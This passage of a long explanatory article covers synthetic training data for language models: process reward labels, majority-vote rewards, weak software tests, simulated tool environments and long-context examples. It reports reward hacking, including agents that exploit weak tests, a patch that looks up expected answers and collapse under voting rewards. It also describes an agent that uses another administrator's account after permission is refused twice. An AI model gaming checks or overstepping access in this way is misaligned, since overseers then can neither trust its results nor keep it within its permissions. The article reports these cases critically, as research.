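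*LSR-Ben* (2026), a more recent dataset of annotated reasoning, needed about 10 minutes and $2 of human work per item. At that pace, annotating the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K would take 12,500 hours. Annotators also make mistakes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) points out that annotators were accepted for PRM800K if they agreed with the correct labels just over 75% of the time.

*Math-Shepherd* replaces the annotators with repeated completions. Wang and colleagues cut a solution off after the step being labeled and have a model finish it N times. The hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, while the soft label is the share that reach it. In the fraction problem, most completions should end with 14 after 5x = 6x − 14 and with 7 after the mistaken 5x = 6x − 7. But if the model corrects the mistake in even one completion and reaches 14,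 the hard label marks the mistaken step as correct.

On 160 steps that the team labelled by hand, hard labels from four completions were right 86% of the time. More completions lowered the accuracy, apparently because they gave more chances to recover from a wrong step by luck. The labels were still useful for RL, where rewarding each step raised Mistral-7B to 84.1% on the grade-school problems and 33.0% on MATH, about two points above RL with the outcome reward model.

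A reward model trained on these labels also beat one trained on PRM800K at choosing solutions to MATH problems. But the automatic dataset was four times as large, and its solutions came from models more similar to those used in the test. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, made a better comparison by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on solutions with and without a mistake. The last column shows the accuracy when the reward model chooses one of eight solutions.

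| Source of the step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Completions, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were clearly the best for finding mistakes, even though there were far fewer of them. Completions look better in the last column because that test checks only the final answer, so a reward model isn't penalized for accepting bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. None of the four beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2. Zhang and colleagues argue that completions measure the chance of eventually reaching the answer, when they should measure whether the current step is correct.

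The team then combined the automatic methods, keeping only the solutions for which the judge and the completions agreed on the location of the first mistake, about 40% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on human labels.

Those labels still needed reference answers. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) avoided them by having a model check each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on every step. The voted labels agreed with the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Reward models trained on the voted labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. The score was 66.4 when the checking model could see the reference answer, because it tended to approve flawed steps that led to the right answer and reject sound ones that didn't.

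In reinforcement learning, the paper's best reward model brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to an average of 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, while checking final answers brought it to 43.9%. Some of this advantage probably comes from the 32-billion-parameter judge used to produce the labels, since checking answers doesn't draw on a larger model. With a version of the reward model that gave verdicts without explanations, the Qwen model averaged only 44.1%.

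Researchers have also automated the labelling of written proofs, which have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) has a model analyse each proof several times and accepts the proof if the model never finds a real problem. This pipeline replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains step-level reward models without step labels or reference answers.

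Large-scale human marking therefore no longer looks necessary for most mathematics, though people still label the test sets used to check the automatic labels. Other subjects are less settled. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that automatic step labels can still be worse than those from judges or people. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which covers writing tests that expose bugs, people checked 450 automatic step labels and corrected 46. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* reports that even the best process reward models struggle outside mathematics, especially with commonsense reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so the label has to come from the outcome of the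 task.

### Using a majority vote as the answer

When a problem has no reference answer, the developer can use the model's most common answer instead. Shafayat and colleagues tested this with RL on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and every solution that agreed with the most common answer got a reward of 1. In the fraction problem, where the correct answer is 14, this method rewards correct solutions if 20 of the 32 end with 14, but it rewards incorrect ones if 20 end with 7.

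Early in training, this worked almost as well as using the correct answers. With two of the three training sets, the model's best scores on new competition problems matched those from RL with reference answers. With all three, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of what RL with reference answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, so all 32 solutions agreed and earned the full reward. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data led to a similar collapse.

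This failure happens because the reward measures agreement, not correctness. A model that answers 14 to every problem gets a perfect score. Voting works at first because the model's most common answer is right more often than a typical single answer, but nothing ensures that this stays true as training changes the model.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to stop training at the peak, which they could find using reference answers for 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems. Another was to collect all the votes from the original model before training, so that training couldn't change the answers the model was graded against. This kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of RL with reference answers on the full set. They could identify the easy problems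 by how often the model's answers agreed, so this remedy needed no labels.

### When the tests are too weak

Weak tests can teach a model to write wrong code. Random grading errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, but a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time. Some agents also interfere with the evaluation. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lists known cases, including agents that exploited a project's version history on SWE-bench and others that replaced parts of a program while it was running. It also cites evidence that training on such behaviour can make a model misbehave in other ways.

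Rajan measured how often tests accept wrong fixes by asking models to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The models saw the issue, the tests and part of the correct fix. Rajan counted a patch only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the correct fix on other inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Without seeing any of the correct fix, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives. Counting only patches that differ on a case the issue describes lowers the rates to 8.2%, 21.8% and 10.2%, respectively.

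Wrong fixes also get into training data when nobody asks for them. Rajan examined 873 SWE-smith trajectories that passed their tests with a patch different from the known fix. In 19.4%, the patch gave a different result on a case the issue described. A model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, and the estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined two models' reviews. No person checked these verdicts. One patch recognised the random numbers the tests used and looked up the expected answers in a table.

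Weak tests may have little effect on the trained model, at least at first. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with about 105 generated tests per task. After 400 steps, the model trained with the generated tests was only 0.2 points better on new tasks. About half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones contained real errors, but the model had made those errors before training too, and they did not become more common. This is reassuring for small models and short training runs, but a large agent working on a whole project has far more opportunity to find exploits.

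A model can write more tests to remedy this, but they need checking too. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the model-written tests failed on the correct fix. A model used to judge whether a new test would block a particular wrong patch was mistaken in 30 of the 61 cases that Rajan could settle by running the code. It marked 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks as repaired, when only one was. The better method is to run each new test on both patches and keep it only if the correct one passes and the wrong one fails. Rajan obtained working tests this way for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

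Developers can also have one model attack the tests while another repairs them. According to Rajan, the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* cut Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking a benchmark of command-line tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%.

Human repairs also leave gaps. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. When Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version, 23 still accepted a wrong patch.

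## Tool-use trajectories

To move a passenger to a later flight, an airline clerk looks up the booking, checks the fare rules, searches for seats, asks which flight the passenger wants and changes the record. People do this kind of work all day, but it rarely produces a trajectory that a model can train on, because the clerk clicks through screens instead of calling tools. The tasks can also be long. *StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026) built synthetic tasks that take 69 tool calls on average. At 30 seconds per call, a person would need about 35 minutes to demonstrate one.

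Live systems are also unsuitable for repeated practice because every attempt changes them. Public tools are safer, but *K2-Horizon* found live tool servers too unstable and too strictly rate-limited to use at scale. *BehaviorPilot* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that some servers charge for access. There are also far more tools than an annotator could learn. The dataset in *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes 4,672 with different names.

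Simulation can replace much of this because the agents in these studies work entirely with text. They read messages, tool descriptions and tool results, and write messages and tool calls. If a small program with an invented database returns the same kind of text as the airline's system, an agent can practise the same skill on it. The developer can also copy the database, reset it after each attempt, and label each attempt by comparing the database before and after.

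### Where the tools come from

Huang and colleagues distinguish three sources of tools: real services, language models that imitate services, and programs written for the purpose. Imitation takes the least work, since a model needs only a tool's description to make up a plausible result. *SynthTools* (2025) used this method to produce 79,925 tasks in 100 fields. In one simulation, an airline's booking tool reports that no seat is available when a flight is full. For part of its data, *K2-Horizon* uses a model that first checks that the call has all the required arguments, no invented ones, and the right types, then writes a result based on the documentation and the earlier calls.

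A tool imitated by a model can contradict itself because no database keeps its answers consistent. A booking made in the third call, for example, may be missing by the twelfth. *ASTRA* (2026) mixes real and imitated tools. It collected documentation for 19,036 tools on 1,585 servers, ran the real tool where a working server existed, and had a model imitate the others using the session's history. It also makes 20% of the imitated calls fail so that the agent is prepared for unreliable services.

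A purpose-written program takes more effort, but it has a real state, so the developer can check what the agent did to it. Another *K2-Horizon* pipeline builds a working environment of this kind from just the name of a domain, such as "flight booking" or "incident triage". Training on invented tools is common among leading open models. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as examples.

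### Building a task backwards

Fei and colleagues begin with sample tasks from benchmarks and other collections, and keep the ones that require reading or changing a system. A model works out what each system would contain. For an online shop, this might be customers, orders, products and stock, along with rules such as no cancellation after shipping. The pipeline writes the systems as Python programs, averaging 51 tools each. Automated checks then run sequences of tools to confirm that reading changes nothing, that each tool that writes data changes only what it should, and that invalid requests fail. The team discards programs it can't repair, leaving 544 environments.

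Next, the pipeline links the tools by dependency. Searching for an order supplies the ID that the cancellation tool needs, and reading the order's status shows whether cancellation is allowed. A path through these links is a plausible workflow. The pipeline fills the database with suitable records, S₀, runs the workflow as a reference, and saves the final state, S_g. The target is the difference between them:

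Δ = Diff(S₀, S_g).

Suppose the workflow searches for a customer called Alice, reads her record and updates her address. Δ then contains one change, the new address. A model uses Δ to write the user's request, which asks for the address change without listing the calls. This is reverse construction, which Josifoski and colleagues also used to generate texts from facts. Here it also ensures that the task is possible, because the reference workflow has already reached the target.

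The request may still not match the target, so an audit checks the target for missing changes that the user wants and extra changes that nobody requested. A change is missing if the request also mentions a new phone number, for example, and there is an extra one if the reference workflow also altered Alice's marketing preferences. The pipeline repairs or rejects such tasks, allowing an extra change only when the environment's rules make it unavoidable, as when a sale reduces stock. The audit also checks for ambiguity, such as two customers called Alice.

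A model then attempts each of the 1,697 tasks several times under three conditions. In direct mode, it gets the whole request at the start. In progressive mode, it gets the request in stages, with each new stage appearing only when the state matches the target so far. In recovery mode, the pipeline interferes during the attempt, perhaps by overwriting an update the model has made, and the model has to notice and repair the damage.

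The pipeline keeps an attempt only if its net change to the database exactly equals Δ, then picks the most efficient remaining attempt for each task and mode. Each of the agent's turns becomes one SFT example, paired with everything the agent had seen up to that point. The dataset has 34,782 examples, a third from each mode. At 69 calls per trajectory, that is enough for about 500 complete trajectories, although 1,697 tasks in three modes could supply 5,091. Either most attempts failed the check or the team used only some of their turns.

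### Scoring an attempt

For RL, Fei and colleagues also give partial credit:

R = M / (N + U).

N is the number of required changes, M is the number made correctly, and U is a penalty for unrequested changes. If the task is to change Alice's address, N is 1. An agent that makes only that change scores 1/(1 + 0) = 1. If it also changes Bob's address, U is 1 and the score falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If it changes only Bob's, it scores 0/(1 + 1) = 0.

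The penalty grows with the damage. Deleting Bob's six-field record adds 6 to U, so an agent that updates Alice's record and deletes Bob's scores 1/7. But when M is 0, the score is 0 whatever U is. An agent that changes only Bob's address therefore scores the same as one that does nothing, though a company would much prefer that the agent did nothing.

When the checker compares states, it has to match bookings by their contents, because two correct attempts may create the same booking under different automatically generated IDs. It ignores the order of items in a list unless the environment records the order separately. The training reward is 90% the score from this comparison and 10% a score for correctly formatted calls.

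Checking the final state is one of four common ways to verify an attempt. The table expands on an example from Fei and colleagues to show how each method would treat three attempts at the Alice task. The third method uses a judge whose rubric (list of criteria) mentions only Alice.

| Check | Alice's address changed by a different route | Both addresses changed | Only Bob's address changed |
|---|---|---|---|
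| Every call succeeded | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Calls match the reference sequence | May reject | Rejects | Rejects |
| Judge with a rubric | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Final state matches | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

Checking the final database state gives the right verdict in all three cases, but it can't judge answers on tasks that don't change the database. If a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, the database ends up the same whether the agent gives the right date or a wrong one. The check also can't detect when an agent skips steps that cancel out. In one *StateForge* hotel task, the user asks the agent to remove an amenity from a hotel's listing and then restore it. An agent that skipped both steps would leave the listing in the same state.

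This may explain a result in *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which combined a final-state score with a score for matching the reference calls. Training worked best when the two scores had equal weight, and worse with either alone. Yuan and colleagues instead choose the check to suit the task. They compare states when the task changes something, and when the task is to find something out, they compare the answer with facts recorded in an earlier run.

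### What the training achieved

Fei and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models, first with SFT and then with RL, and tested them on three benchmarks. τ²-Bench consists of customer service conversations in airline, retail and telecom settings. In DeepPlanning Shopping, the model has to put together a shopping basket that satisfies limits on products, promotions and budget. In BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn, it has to handle a series of requests, and sometimes a necessary tool or detail is missing. The scores are percentages.

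| Model | τ²-Bench | Shopping | BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 84.40 | 35.83 | 25.25 |
| 4B, after SFT | 85.33 | 42.50 | 27.00 |
| 4B, after SFT and RL | 91.17 | 43.33 | 27.25 |
| 9B, before training | 88.93 | 40.83 | 25.00 |
| 9B, after SFT | 90.57 | 45.83 | 26.63 |
| 9B, after SFT and RL | 91.74 | 46.67 | 26.75 |

Training on the synthetic data raised the 4B model's score by 6.8 points to 91.17% on τ²-Bench, and by 2.0 points to 27.25% on BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn. Most of the gap between the two scores existed before training, so a high τ²-Bench score is weak evidence of the data's value without the base model's score for comparison. Both base models already scored 100% on the telecom part of τ²-Bench.

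The BFCL score was particularly low, at 13.5%, when a necessary tool was missing. All the StateForge tasks can be completed with the tools provided, so the model gets no practice at noticing when it can't proceed. In *ASTRA*, SFT similarly lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score on these questions from 39.5% to 25.5%. RL then raised it to 56.0%, with irrelevant tools added to the list so that the model had to learn which ones to ignore.

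BFCL scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test, so only comparisons within one paper mean much. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 68.38% on the multi-turn part in *ASTRA* and 18.88% in *StateForge*. The 8B model from *EnvFactory* scored 49.00% in its own paper and 10.75% in *StateForge*.

SFT on direct trajectories alone raised the 4B model's shopping score to 40.83% but lowered its τ²-Bench score from 84.40% to 80.20%. Adding progressive trajectories raised the scores to 43.33% and 84.93%, respectively. Training only on complete requests followed by flawless execution thus prepared the model poorly for conversations in which the customer explains things gradually. Adding recovery trajectories as well raised the τ²-Bench score to 85.33% and lowered the shopping score to 42.50%, but both changes are small enough to be noise.

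Synthetic trajectories can also make a good model worse. Fei and colleagues trained the same 4B model separately on data from *EnvFactory* and from EnvScaler, a third synthetic dataset. Its shopping score fell from 35.83% to 11.67% with the *EnvFactory* data and 15.00% with the EnvScaler data, and its τ²-Bench score fell to 74.09% and 68.60%. Yet in tests by Xu and colleagues, SFT on the *EnvFactory* data had raised the older Qwen3-4B from 33.50% to 44.25% on BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn. Perhaps the newer model already handled such tasks better than the demonstrations did, so imitating them lowered its scores. Fei and colleagues' comparison isn't entirely even, since the datasets differ in size and they didn't equalise the amount of training.

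### How other pipelines differ

Yuan and colleagues use two kinds of environment. The first kind is eight families of systems from other developers, whose tools and rules don't reflect the assumptions of a model that generates everything. An agent explores one of these systems until it achieves something, a model writes a request for that outcome, and a second agent carries out the request from the original state. The second kind is 191 synthetic domains, which the team also combines in groups of two to four. In one combined task, an agent updates a phone reminder using the content of a note about a call with a supplier.

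The resulting dataset has 30,395 verified trajectories averaging 6.3 calls each, so it favours breadth over length, unlike StateForge. SFT on it raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on τ²-Bench from 52.4% to 85.1%. The team then returned to chosen points in the model's own attempts, restored the state and tried alternative next steps. They paired steps that led to success with steps that led to failure, which produced preference data without human judgement. DPO on these pairs raised the score to 88.2%.

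*EnvFactory* is much smaller, with 85 environments and 2,575 trajectories, but it starts from real documentation. One agent searches the web for services worth copying, another writes the code, and a third tests it. When linking tools, the pipeline separates information a user would have from information only in the system. A traveller can name a city, for example, but the hotel's internal ID has to come from an earlier search. Performance rose with the number of environments, though going from 75 to 85 helped less than going from 50 to 75.

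More environments may just repeat the same skills. Huang and colleagues note that finding a passenger's ID before looking up a booking is the same exercise as finding a customer's ID before looking up an order. They had a model sort existing trajectories into 100 behaviours, such as recovering from an error, and built tasks in 100 environments to target those behaviours. After each round of training, they tested the model on every behaviour and divided the next batch of tasks among the behaviours in proportion to how often the model failed at each.

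Three such rounds raised the average from 48.5% to 52.3% on the multi-turn part of BFCL V4. The number of tasks also grew from about 4,000 to 10,000, so some of that gain may have come from the extra data. Still, the final 8B model averaged 40.6% over three benchmarks, compared with 35.9% for a Qwen model four times its size that did not receive this training.

### From simulated to real systems

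The best evidence that simulated practice carries over to real tools comes from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses real servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for software to offer tools to a model. Training on *EnvFactory* data raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 5.2% to 13.8%. The model from Yuan and colleagues went from 16.9% to 56.2%, although some of its training data came from systems that other people had built. These agents had learned something general about using tools, because they could apply it to tools outside the training environments.

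Training in one simulation may not improve performance even in another simulation. The *EnvFactory* environments cover seven fields, including travel and commerce but not telecom. After training on them, Qwen3-8B improved on the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench but fell from 21.9% to 13.2% on telecom.

The experiments behind these figures compare a model before and after training, or one synthetic dataset with another, so they don't show how simulated trajectories compare with ones recorded by people. To settle the question, someone would have to record people solving the same tasks with the same tools, then train the same model on equal amounts of each kind of data.

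Simulation is also more expensive for computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary desktop programs through the screen. Crouse and colleagues cite OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, as a system whose state may be accessible but which could be too expensive to run at scale. A developer can simulate an online shop with a few tables, but simulating a desktop requires the actual operating system and applications.

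### Simulated users

When a model writes a request from a list of tool calls, the request often reads like the list. Crouse and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to check all the showtimes for a film and then book two tickets for the first one. A real customer would probably just ask for two tickets. Their pipeline therefore tells the model not to mention some randomly chosen calls in the request, so the agent has to work out that it needs the showtimes.

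With 2,000 training examples, a Llama model scored 24.1% on BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn when the requests didn't spell out every call, compared with 15.0% when they did. Xu and colleagues also made requests shorter and vaguer, replacing IDs with phrases that refer to the context and leaving out steps the agent could infer. In a test with 250 trajectories, these changes raised scores by only 0.4 to 1.0 points. Their original requests already left internal IDs for the agent to find, so there was probably less to fix.

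Real customers also reveal what they want gradually. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) uses simulated users who refine their requirements and ask follow-up questions based on the results so far. Training on simulated data alone brought its language model to 60 points on τ²-Bench without RL aimed at tool use. In *K2-Horizon*, the simulated user receives the agent's replies but never its reasoning or tool calls, so it can't help the agent with information that a real customer wouldn't have.

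Simulated users can still be too cooperative. In StateForge's progressive mode, each stage of the request must keep everything from earlier stages and add to it, so a customer can't give one address and then correct it. The customer also waits until the agent has reached the required state before revealing the next part of the request.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) is about this difference between real and simulated users. It cites *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri and colleagues, whose title describes simulated users as unreliable proxies for people in tests of agents. The problem affects evaluation as well as training, because τ²-Bench also uses a simulated user. An agent trained with one simulated customer may do well with another but less well with an impatient person who has misread the bill.

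### Systems that can't be copied

Sometimes the developer has descriptions of a company's tools but can't use the system behind them. Crouse and colleagues note that security rules may keep language models away from the data, access may be too expensive, or the tools may come from several sources and share no database. In these cases the developer has no final state to check.

The method first has a model write a sequence of calls, with placeholders for results that don't exist yet. The booking call, for example, takes "the first showtime from call 1" as its time. The pipeline keeps only the largest group of connected calls and has the model write a matching request. It then checks consistency through back translation, giving a model only the request and the tools and having it reproduce the calls. If any specific value in the original calls, such as the film's title or the number of tickets,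 is missing from the new ones, the pipeline discards the example. Finally, a model invents the tool results.

Removing back translation lowered the score in the 2,000-example experiment from 24.1% to 15.9%, so the check is clearly useful. But the check shows only that the calls match the request, and no system confirms that the calls would work.

Training on the full dataset of 5,000 conversations raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn from 9.3% to 27.0%. Its average on τ²-Bench rose only from 17.0% to 17.6%, with a gain on airline tasks and a loss on telecom. Crouse and colleagues intend their approach for developers who can't get a suitable simulation. They accept that where one exists, a method that uses its state would almost certainly do better on complex tasks.

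### Faulty environments

A model trained on simulated tools can learn the wrong lesson about how real software behaves. In one conversation from Crouse and colleagues, a user wants a new account with a secure 16-character password. The agent makes up a password and calls the registration tool. The simulated tool rejects the call with an error requesting a password length and a choice of character types, which are the arguments of a separate password generator. The agent then calls the generator. A real registration service would probably have accepted the first password, and its error messages would not describe other tools. The pipeline relies on error messages pointing to the right solution, which makes recovery look easier than it is.

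Programs have faults too. *ASTRA* builds its RL environments by breaking questions into smaller ones with known answers. A model writes a tool for each smaller question, and the tool passes if its output contains the answer. This check alone would also pass a tool that returned the answer regardless of its input. An agent trained on such a tool could earn the reward even when it called the tool with the wrong arguments.

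A poorly chosen reward can also make training collapse. *ASTRA* tested a reward that counted only the share of smaller questions answered. The agent made more and more calls, since extra calls carried no penalty and might turn up another answer, until training collapsed. When the reward was answers per call, the agent became reluctant to use tools at all, and training collapsed again. The version that worked combines the two. With n questions, n̂ of them answered and c calls, the reward is 2n̂/(n + c). Answering four out of four questions in four calls scores 1, and taking twelve calls scores 0.5.

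The final-state reward in StateForge is harder to exploit in this way because unrequested changes lower it. However, it only accounts for changes that the database records. If the simulated state does not record sent emails, an agent could email every customer and still score 1.

### Actions without permission

One recovery trajectory in *StateForge* comes from the hotel amenity task. The agent is acting under an administrator's account, and just before it removes the amenity, the pipeline demotes that user to an ordinary customer. The system rejects the removal for lack of permission, and rejects it again when the agent tries a moderator's account. The agent then finds another administrator's account and uses it to remove and restore the amenity. The pipeline gives the first user the administrator role back, the final state matches the target, and the trajectory counts as a successful recovery.

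A company would see this as a security incident, because after two refusals the agent kept looking for an account that had permission. SFT on this trajectory makes each of those steps more likely. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that a matching state doesn't establish that an action was authorised or safe. In their environment the agent can act as anyone, because the tools take the user's ID as an ordinary argument. A real login would normally prevent this, but an agent with access to several accounts or stored passwords could do much the same.

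Task selection makes the problem worse. StateForge leaves out tasks with no net change, but no change is usually the right outcome when the agent should refuse a request. The agent therefore trains on many examples of getting past an obstacle and none of stopping at one.

*Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this by checking individual decisions as well as the outcome. In one example, a customer asks to exchange a bottle and a lamp but then confirms only the lamp. The shop's system would accept a call that exchanges both, so a filter that checks only whether calls succeed would keep it. The method trains the model on a call only if the system accepted it, the IDs in it appeared earlier in the visible conversation, and the whole task succeeded. Rejected calls stay in the context, so the model learns to continue after an error without learning to make it.

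Training on data built and selected this way raised Qwen3-8B from 25.0% to 74.2% on τ²-Bench, though the team's new tasks also contributed. The check on IDs would not have stopped the agent in the hotel task, because the agent had looked up the administrator's account before removing the amenity, so the ID was already in the conversation.

To catch unauthorised actions, the developer has to make permission part of the task. The environment could record which account the agent may use and count any action under another account as a failure. In some tasks, the correct outcome could be to refuse. The permission rules have to come from the organisation that will use the agent. If a model invents them along with the rest of the environment, the agent may learn permissions that differ from the real ones.

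## Long-context data

When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, its developers judged it largely impractical to have people annotate long inputs, because reading them is slow and tedious, so they relied mainly on synthetic data. Llama 3 has a context length of 128,000 tokens, or roughly 300 pages. Users fill that space with contracts, company reports and software projects, and an agent's record of its own tool calls can grow just as long. Human-written training examples are mostly short, and *WildLong* (2025) describes the lack of good long ones as a major bottleneck.

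An annotator has to read a long document before writing a question about it, but a pipeline can first pick a passage containing the answer, have a model write a question about that passage, and then attach the question to the whole document. The model reads only a few pages, so writing the question takes about the same compute however long the document is. *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) made long training examples using only a short-context model, a search tool and a collection of documents.

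Starting from a passage also avoids a circular problem that Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generalizing From Short to Long*. To write good questions about a whole long document, a model must already understand long documents, which is the skill the developer wants to teach.

### Building a long example

The simplest method is to write a question from one passage and train the model to answer it from the whole document. Meta split long documents into sections of 8,000 tokens and had an earlier Llama 3 model write questions and answers about randomly chosen sections. Suppose page 40 of a 200-page annual report says that the company closed its Lyon warehouse in March. The earlier model writes a question about the closing date, and the model in training has to find the answer in the full report. But if page 150 says the company reopened the warehouse in May, a question about whether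 it is still open gets the wrong label, because the earlier model saw only the section containing page 40.

*LongMagpie* (2025) needs even less preparation. It gives a document to a post-trained model and lets the model continue the text. The model typically writes a question, because such models have learned that a user's request follows a document.

To create training summaries of long documents, Meta used a model with an 8,000-token context to summarise each section and then summarise the summaries. A 100,000-token novel would have 13 sections. In training, the long-context model receives the full novel and learns to produce the final summary. However, the final summary can't include details that the section summaries left out. If the gardener's muddy boots seem unimportant in chapter 2, the first summary may omit them, and the final one can't explain how the detective solved the case.

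A pipeline can also write questions that require combining facts from several passages. For example, page 12 of a hospital's records might list Brandt pumps in Ward C, and page 230 might mention that Brandt has recalled its pumps. The question would be which ward has to replace its equipment. In code, a program can find the connections between files. Meta's pipeline read the import statements in a software project, removed a file that at least five other files used, and asked the model which files depended on it and what the missing code was. The import statements provide a reference answer to the question about which files depended on it.

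Zhu and colleagues do the reverse and build a long context around an existing short question, a method they call context synthesis. In one example, the question asks which teams the footballer Harry Kane plays for and mentions the boots he wears. The human-written answer is Tottenham Hotspur and England. GPT-4o-mini used the question and answer to write a biography of Kane that mentions the teams and the boots in different paragraphs. The pipeline then added nine texts written for other questions as distractions.

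This is also reverse construction, and the text may not fit the answer. For another question, "What was the inter-annotator agreement?", the human answer says only that at least two annotators verified every pair, presumably because the original paper gave no figure. But the text GPT-4o-mini wrote gives the agreement as 85%. Training on this example teaches the model to ignore a figure that the text states.

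### Documents that memory can't answer

A model could answer the question about Harry Kane without reading the biography. If many training examples are like this, the model may learn to rely on memory instead of the document, which is a problem when, for example, a user's contract has unusual terms.

In *Learning to Learn from Context* (September 2026), Wu, Xiao and colleagues therefore altered the 3,515 public documents they collected, which included court opinions, company filings and internet standards. They had a model rename the people and organisations, change the numbers, renumber the sections and shuffle the lists. In one check, a model that wasn't given the document answered every question about a well-known technical standard correctly before the rewriting, but scored almost zero afterwards.

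Each question comes with a rubric of at least seven criteria. A teacher model answers once with the altered document and once without it, and a judge scores both answers. The pipeline keeps the question if the answer with the document meets at least 60% of the criteria, the answer without it meets at most 30%, and the difference is at least 40 percentage points. With ten criteria, scores of 6 and 3 fail because the difference is only 30 points. About a third of the questions failed at first, and the pipeline gave each a second attempt.

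SFT on the 9,625 resulting examples raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on CL-bench from 13.7% to 22.8%. CL-bench has 1,899 long-document tasks, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion. RL with the rubrics as the reward raised the score to 24.6%, and no human annotators were involved in the process.

It is less clear how much of this gain came from the alterations. Training on 3,000 filtered examples gave 19.2%, compared with 17.8% for 3,000 unfiltered ones. Both sets used altered documents, so this comparison tests the filter but not the alterations. The model also improved more on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles with no long document, than on any of the long-context tests, rising from 47.4% to 63.8%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from imitating the reasoning of a far larger teacher.

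Wu and colleagues found a larger gain on fictional documents, from 17.5% to 31.1%, than on public ones, from 9.0% to 12.2%, so better recall of public documents can't explain most of the gain. A possible drawback is that altered documents contain false statements. The model's score on a test of factual recall fell from 20.9% to 18.7% after SFT, though this small drop could have other causes.

### A comparison with human-annotated data

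Zhu and colleagues tested context synthesis on eight tasks from LongBench, a benchmark of questions and summaries based on long documents. They took 200 human-annotated examples from each task's training set, 1,600 in total, and used GPT-4o-mini to make two versions of them, one with new questions and answers for the original documents and one with new documents for the original questions and answers. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on a large set of short chat data plus one of the two versions. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the output matches a reference answer or summary.

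| Long examples added | Questions on one document | Questions on several documents | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 17.5 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Model writes the question and answer | 26.9 | 22.3 | 27.5 | 25.4 |
| Model writes the document | 39.0 | 45.4 | 31.4 | 38.6 |

The researchers also trained on the human-annotated examples with their original documents. Context synthesis matched or beat this approach on summaries and on questions about one document, but did worse on questions about several documents.

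This result is weaker evidence for replacing annotators than it seems, because people had written all the questions and answers in the successful version. The model supplied only the documents, which usually cost less. When the model wrote the questions and answers, the average was only 2 points higher than with short data alone, compared with 15 points higher for context synthesis. Context synthesis is useful to a developer who already has human-written questions about short texts and wants to use them for long-context training.

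Some of the 15 points may also reflect the form of the answers. LongBench gives higher scores to answers that use the same few words as the reference, and the human answers came from the same tasks as the test. On tasks outside the training data, the gains over short data were smaller. The model's score for finding several hidden numbers in a long text rose from 91.6% to 96.5%, and its score on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, rose from 71.4% to 76.2%. The QuALITY scores match 15 and 16 correct answers out of 21, so that improvement may be a single question.

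### Why developers disagree

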